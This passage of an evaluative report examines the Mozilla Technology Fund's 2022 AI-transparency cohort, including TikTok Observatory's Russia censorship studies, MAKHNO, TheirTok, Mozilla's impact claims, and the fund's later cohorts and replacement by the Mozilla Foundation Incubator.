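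Some accounts escaped the upload ban. The Russian film site Kinopoisk had new videos on its page in July, visible from both Russia and Italy. Romano told Euronews (*TikTok is still promoting banned Russian content to users, says report*, 2022) that the team had found six or seven such accounts and that there were probably more.

The team suspected that TikTok wanted to look compliant while keeping the app attractive to Russians. A technical mistake could also explain the empty pages, if TikTok had applied its filter to profiles but not to feeds. The exempt accounts are harder to explain as a mistake, but the researchers had no evidence from inside the company for either explanation.

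### Did the reports change TikTok's policy?

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one the Observatory's team made to Mozilla, that its reports "forced the platform to fix its policy". Jayasuriya considers this a massive impact for a $50,000 grant.

The clearest effect was that TikTok admitted the foreign block, which it confirmed to VICE after the first report. VICE published the confirmation in *TikTok’s Censorship in Russia Is Giving Putin Exactly What He Wants*. Faddoul says that TikTok acknowledged the block only when journalists began asking about his team's findings. VICE reported that Russian users had noticed the block within minutes, so Tracking Exposed was not quite the first to spot it, as it had claimed to be, but the team gave reporters systematic evidence to put to the company.

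The upload loophole is a less certain case. TikTok closed it ten days after the first report described it publicly and two weeks after VICE's story on the paid influencers. Either could have helped, but TikTok might have closed it anyway, since it had already announced the ban it was failing to enforce. Its spokesperson, Jamie Favazza, told the Washington Post that the company had made no changes in Russia since 6 March, then added that it was still working on enforcement.

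The second report came out nearly three weeks after the loophole closed, so it can't have been the cause. On 20 April, Tracking Exposed wrote in *TikTok content restrictions in Russia* (2022) that TikTok had made changes in response to scrutiny "from us and others". It linked to a TikTok statement with figures for removed videos and labelled state media accounts. TikTok had announced the labels on 4 March, before any of the reports, and the videos Tracking Exposed had studied were still available.

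On 17 June six Republican U.S. senators wrote to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, asking what TikTok had done about the pro-war videos and whether the Russian government had contacted it. They used the second report's figures, which is good evidence that the research reached lawmakers. The team described the letter as "summoning" Chew to explain and fix the policy, but the senators only requested information and noted that TikTok appeared to have closed the loophole in March.

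Thirteen days later, TikTok stated in its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022) that videos from accounts outside Russia were not available in the country. It did not indicate that the letter had prompted the disclosure. The foreign block remained, and the August study found new inconsistencies. By then TikTok had disclosed more about its policy and closed one gap, but it had not met the researchers' demands for a clear explanation and access to data.

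### MAKHNO: recording what disappears

The Observatory noticed the Russian block because it happened to be watching at the time. MAKHNO's partners wanted a standing system for recording such cases on several platforms. Users would submit links to content that seemed at risk, with a short explanation, and the software would monitor whether the content stayed available in different countries.

OONI, one of the partners, already collected evidence of network censorship and published it as open data. MAKHNO would extend this work to censorship by the platforms, which a network test can miss because the connection still works.

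Checking whether a video is still available in each country would help explain why it disappeared. A disappearance only in Russia suggests geoblocking, but if the video is gone everywhere, the cause is less clear because its author may have deleted it.

Claudio Agosti, the founder of Tracking Exposed, told the Mozilla Foundation that the team wanted to publish its data but could not automatically release everything that platforms had removed. Some of it might be abusive, and the records might contain other people's personal data, so the team needed a reliable way to clean the material first. If cleaning takes out a removed post, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the platform was right to remove it.

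Recruiting users was also difficult. Agosti had interviewed video creators about a different tool that would have given them more control over YouTube recommendations. They liked the idea but did not want to lose YouTube's favour. The people with the most to report may also be those who depend most on the platform. Even with many volunteers, MAKHNO could document individual removals but not estimate how common they were, because users would submit the links they already worried about.

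MAKHNO was a prototype when Mozilla profiled it in 2022, and the team was still looking for programmers. They hoped to have a working mobile version by the end of that year and a free software library by 2023. Agosti saw the underlying problem as the power of a few large platforms, and he did not expect the tool to solve it. He favoured a "fediverse", a network of independently run sites that can communicate with one another.

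### TheirTok: borrowing someone else's feed

Tomo Kihara's projects were meant to show ordinary people how much recommendations differ. TheirTok grew out of TheirTube, a YouTube site that offered six personas: a conspiracist, a climate denier, a conservative, a liberal, a prepper and a fruitarian. According to STARTS Prize's *TheirTube*, Kihara based each persona on interviews with real YouTube users. He then created six accounts that subscribed to and watched the channels those users followed. Kihara told the Mozilla Foundation that NOS, using its election version of the site, had found that extreme views were recommended more often than centrist ones.

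For TheirTok, Kihara planned a workshop in Amsterdam on 8 June 2022. Each participant would use a new TikTok account to play a fictional person, such as someone melancholic, and linger on videos that person might like. They would then compare how their feeds developed. In his early trials, Kihara often saw videos of street violence and teenagers harming themselves. He planned to launch the tool that winter.

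Researchers can use a staged persona to show that a pattern of behaviour leads to certain recommendations, but not to measure how many real people behave that way. Real users have mixed interests and change their minds. Someone playing a melancholic person may choose sad videos more consistently than a melancholic person would, so the resulting feed partly reflects the participant's idea of melancholy.

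TheirTube's interviews gave its personas a firmer basis, but each persona still reduced a person to a list of channels. Kihara could attribute the self-harm videos to the persona's behaviour only if he ran other new accounts at the same time and found that they did not receive similar videos. The Observatory's third study also used artificial accounts, but one was enough because the study tested only whether blocked videos could reach a Russian feed.

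### Access to TikTok's data since 2022

The Observatory's team now works as AI Forensics, which won a second award from the fund in 2023. For that year, it planned to make the software robust enough for other investigators, train people from less represented communities to use it, and build a live display of trending videos around the world.

In July 2022 TikTok promised some data to "selected researchers". The EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers who meet its conditions a legal right to request public data from the largest platforms, and from October 2025 researchers approved by national regulators could also apply for non-public data. That same month the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. The Act does not cover TikTok's operations in Russia, as Romano and colleagues point out, so anyone repeating their three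 studies would probably still need a Russian IP address and an automated browser.

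## Impact: what Mozilla measured and what became of the fund

Mozilla published its assessment of the first cohort, *2022 Impact Summary* (Jayasuriya, 2024), in August 2024, well over a year after the awards ended. In it, the officer who had run the cohort judged it "a success". Most of the evidence comes from the awardees' own reports to Mozilla about their projects.

Mozilla's claims fall into three groups that need different evidence. A team can prove that it produced something, such as code or a study, by publishing it. It needs evidence from outside the team to show that others use the work. Effects on companies or the public are the hardest to establish because something else may have caused them.

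| | Claims in Mozilla's report |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Four projects built new infrastructure and four did maintenance; Fair EVA made a database of voice recognition vendors; TheirTok made a tool for analysing TikTok |
| Use by others | Four projects gained users and four gained contributors; two had more software depending on their code; other projects used the tools for collecting TikTok data |
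| Effects | Large platforms changed their behaviour; policymakers learned of pressing problems; teenagers became more critical of their TikTok feeds; university staff and students discussed AI |

The evidence is strongest for the outputs, and it shows what became of two plans from 2022. Fair EVA told Mozilla that it had launched its database of companies that sell or use voice recognition, which was missing from the results Mozilla announced in 2023. TheirTok's team built an open-source analyser that collects data from real, logged-in TikTok users. "Infrastructure" is used loosely here, though. In *Project Impact* (Jayasuriya, 2024), one unnamed team counts all of its tools as infrastructure because it built its software from scratch.

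Jayasuriya's boldest claim is that the projects "changed the behavior of large platforms". The only example is TikTok, where the evidence for disclosure is stronger than the evidence for a change of policy. The claim about teenagers comes from an unnamed team, probably TheirTok, which held workshops and exhibited at a public library. Young visitors may well have left more sceptical, but the only evidence is the team's own impression.

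Press coverage is harder to interpret. *Qualitative Measures* (Jayasuriya, 2024) mentions coverage in the Washington Post, the Financial Times and the Dutch newspaper NRC, which shows that journalists found the work useful. Jayasuriya adds that the coverage helped awardees influence "the use of AI in real-world applications", but gives no example.

### Four projects out of five

Jayasuriya reports the survey results as percentages. With only five projects, they are easier to read as counts:

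| What projects reported | Share | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| More contributors | 80% | 4 |
| New users | 80% | 4 |
| Having become more sustainable | 80% | 4 |
| Building new infrastructure | 80% | 4 |
| Doing ongoing maintenance | 80% | 4 |
| More inbound dependencies | 40% | 2 |

One project reported no gain on each of the first five measures, but Jayasuriya doesn't say which. It could be the same project every time or a different one for each measure, in which case no project reported gains on all five. One different answer would change any of these figures by 20 percentage points.

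The survey also omits the size of the gains, so a project with one new user counts the same as one with ten thousand. More contributors may not mean more volunteers, since Fair EVA told Mozilla it had used the award to pay contributors. A project can really only show that it is sustainable after the money has run out, and Fair EVA's software library has had no new release since January 2023.

Mozilla had no comparison group. It had picked teams with working prototypes, and they might have gained users without an award. Mozilla could have asked the same questions of applicants it had narrowly turned down. With so few projects, the comparison would have been rough, but it would have given some idea of what the money added.

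Mozilla had used an outside evaluator, Simply Secure (now called Superbloom), for both MOSS and its wider fellowships and awards. The evaluation of the fellowships and awards used three surveys and 47 interviews, including some with other funders and Mozilla staff, according to Superbloom's *Reflections on the Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Impact Evaluation*. The evaluators found that every funder struggles to define impact, and advised that programmes include ways to track it from the start.

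### Little downstream use

Jayasuriya acknowledges one weakness: "we did not see a huge downstream impact with our 2022 cohort". In open-source software, a project is downstream of another if it builds on the other's code. One example is an inbound dependency, where someone else's program needs the project's code to run. Two projects reported more inbound dependencies, but this is compatible with Jayasuriya's remark because the increase could be from none to one.

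The admission matters because Jayasuriya writes that the fund's "ultimate goal" is to help open-source projects grow and last so that they can supply building blocks to others. The first cohort's results were modest by that standard, though the teams' outputs and publicity better support the verdict of success.

Other open-source projects used the cohort's TikTok scrapers, which collect data from the platform automatically. TheirTok's team reported that other artists and a PhD researcher had adopted its analyser. The awardees also contributed improvements to other projects whose code they relied on.

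Downstream use only partly measures this cohort's impact. Algowritten's app and TheirTok were for the general public, who don't build software on them, and the TikTok Observatory's reports probably mattered more than its code. Counting dependencies can also miss people who copy and adapt the code, as the broadcaster NOS had done with TheirTube.

The state of the code may have been another obstacle. The Observatory's team had been developing tools for investigating platforms for more than seven years when it received its second award. Mozilla Foundation (2023) described the code for those tools as "quite difficult to work with" and not well tested or documented. This description covers all of the team's tools, so the newest ones may have been in better shape, but outsiders would have had trouble building on code in that condition.

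### Looser milestones, maintenance and "risky bets"

Jayasuriya also treats the cohort as a test of three ideas about funding open-source software. The first was to give teams more freedom. MOSS had held awardees to strict milestones, much like a contract, while the new fund let them adjust their plans but still expected good work. In its final report, Algowritten's team praised Mozilla as a funder that understood "how to balance accountability and trust".

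This suggests that at least one team liked the arrangement, though grantees have good reason to be polite to a funder that may support them again, as Mozilla did with the Observatory's team. Kihara's switch from YouTube to TikTok is better evidence that the flexibility helped, because a strict contract might have held Kihara to translating TheirTube after others had already adapted it. Mozilla's report does not compare each team's original plan with what it delivered, which would be necessary to judge the drawbacks of that flexibility.

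The second idea was to pay for maintenance as well as new features. Teams under pressure to add features often take shortcuts that make later changes harder, a problem programmers call technical debt. Fair EVA said its award had paid for user documentation and a better code structure. Another team reorganised its code, added systematic tests of its individual parts and removed outside software it didn't need. A third paid its senior developer in advance for cleanup and six months of maintenance.

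These accounts are more useful than general praise because they describe specific work, and anyone can check changes to public code. They show that the teams spent money on maintenance, but not that the money kept the projects going. In one example under this heading, the team says that its organisation has grown and improved its "internal processes", which isn't software work.

The third idea was to make "risky bets" on new projects. Jayasuriya's examples are the Observatory and TheirTok's analyser. TheirTok's team said the award had allowed it to build the analyser. The Observatory's team, now called AI Forensics, said the results had been "very helpful" in raising money. Both statements are believable, but neither team can know what it would have done without Mozilla's support.

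Mozilla also limited its risks by requiring a working prototype. The Observatory was new, but Jayasuriya writes that the team modelled it on tools they had already built for platforms such as Facebook. TheirTok was arguably riskier, because the prototype behind Kihara's application was for YouTube.

A funder that takes real risks should expect some failures, but Mozilla's report identifies none. It attributes quotations to every team except MAKHNO's, though some of the unattributed ones may be from MAKHNO. Without an account of what went wrong, other funders can't tell whether Mozilla's risky projects succeeded or its projects were never very risky.

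### The 2023 and 2024 cohorts

The fund ran twice more:

| Cohort | Theme | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bias and transparency in AI | 5 | $233,390 |
| 2023 | Auditing tools for AI systems | 8 | $400,000 |
| 2024 | AI for environmental justice | 10 | $500,000 |
| All three | | 23 | $1,133,390 |

The fund "intentionally cast a wide net" for its first cohort, including art and creative writing, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Technology Fund (MTF)*. It narrowed the second theme to auditing, the systematic examination of how an AI system behaves. Jayasuriya explains that the first cohort had shown that auditing tools lacked resources. A narrower theme also gave the teams a better chance of using each other's work. Deb Raji, who had sat on the first selection committee, and Abeba Birhane, another AI researcher, helped design the new call.

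Several of the 2023 projects, like those in the first cohort, observed companies from the outside. CrossOver, by the Finnish group Check First, used devices in volunteers' homes to imitate ordinary users of sites such as YouTube and Google News. It compared the recommendations those devices received with data from the platforms' own data services, where these existed. Gigbox collected data from people who work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. Another project gathered the reports that landlords buy on prospective tenants, and accounts from renters who had been turned down.

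Other projects were for people who could run or inspect a system directly. Evaluation Harness and Zeno let users test AI models, while Reward Reports helped designers compare how a system behaved over time with how they had expected it to behave. The eighth award, not counting AI Forensics' second, went to open checklists of AI risks, because auditing firms kept theirs confidential.

The fund's theme shifted from bias and transparency to AI and the environment in 2024. Jayasuriya describes its two aims as reducing the environmental damage from AI and using AI to address environmental problems. CodeCarbon, for example, measures the carbon footprint of running software, while MethaneMapper looks for methane leaks in satellite data.

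The winners' locations also changed. Six of the eight 2023 projects were from the United States, and the other two were from Finland and France. The 2024 winners announced in Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source AI for Environmental Justice* (2024) included teams from India, Kenya, Paraguay and Uganda. This fits Jayasuriya's suspicion that the first theme had put off applicants in some regions, though a list of winners can't show who applied.

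### From the fund to the Incubator

In August 2024 Jayasuriya still described the fund as running and promised impact reports on the later cohorts. The Mozilla Foundation then restructured, and on 30 October its executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff that the advocacy and global programmes divisions no longer existed, TechSpot reported. The Foundation cut 30% of its workforce. Its spokesperson said in Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) that this meant "ending some of the work we have historically pursued" in order to focus.

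TechSpot reported a staff of around 120 when the cuts began. Mozilla's *2025 Social & Environmental Impact (SEI) Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 85 at the end of 2024, which is about what a 30% cut would leave.

In an undated notice in *What We Fund*, Mozilla Foundation said new grantmaking programmes were "on hold" while it developed a strategy, and that it hoped to say more about the strategy in 2025. It was not accepting applications. The notice does not mention the layoffs, and neither news report mentions the fund. The timing suggests a connection, but Mozilla has not publicly confirmed one.

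The fund has not reopened. Another version of Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* lists it among "Past Grantmaking Programs", so the 2024 cohort was apparently its last. Mozilla has given reasons for changing its grantmaking in general, but none for ending this fund. In *Funding the Future of Trustworthy Tech*, Mozilla Foundation argued that good projects spend too much time looking for money and need longer support than a single grant provides. It called 2025 "a year of experimentation" and considered an accelerator, which combines funding with intensive advice.

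The result was the Mozilla Foundation Incubator, which opened on 6 November 2025. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) argued that the incubator was needed because of the "valley of death" between a prototype and a project that can sustain itself. Superbloom's evaluators had described much the same problem in Mozilla's earlier programmes, whose alumni found few sources of further funding.

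In practice, the Incubator looks like a replacement for the fund, though the announcement did not call it one. It keeps the themed calls, the cohorts with mentors and the commitment to openness, and Mozilla Foundation still lists paying down technical debt among the uses of the money. Its first cohort had four projects, none of them from the fund's 2022 awards. Three had received 2024 awards from the fund: MethaneMapper, CodeCarbon and an air quality forecaster for Asunción in Paraguay. The fourth, from Argentina, helps communities expose bias in large language models.

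The main change is a second stage of funding. For its next round, on AI and democracy, Mozilla offered ten projects $50,000 each, the fund's old maximum, and planned to give two of them a further $250,000 each. The planned total of $1 million is nearly as much as the fund awarded in three years. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries, so fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. AI auditing and governance tools were among the most competitive areas.
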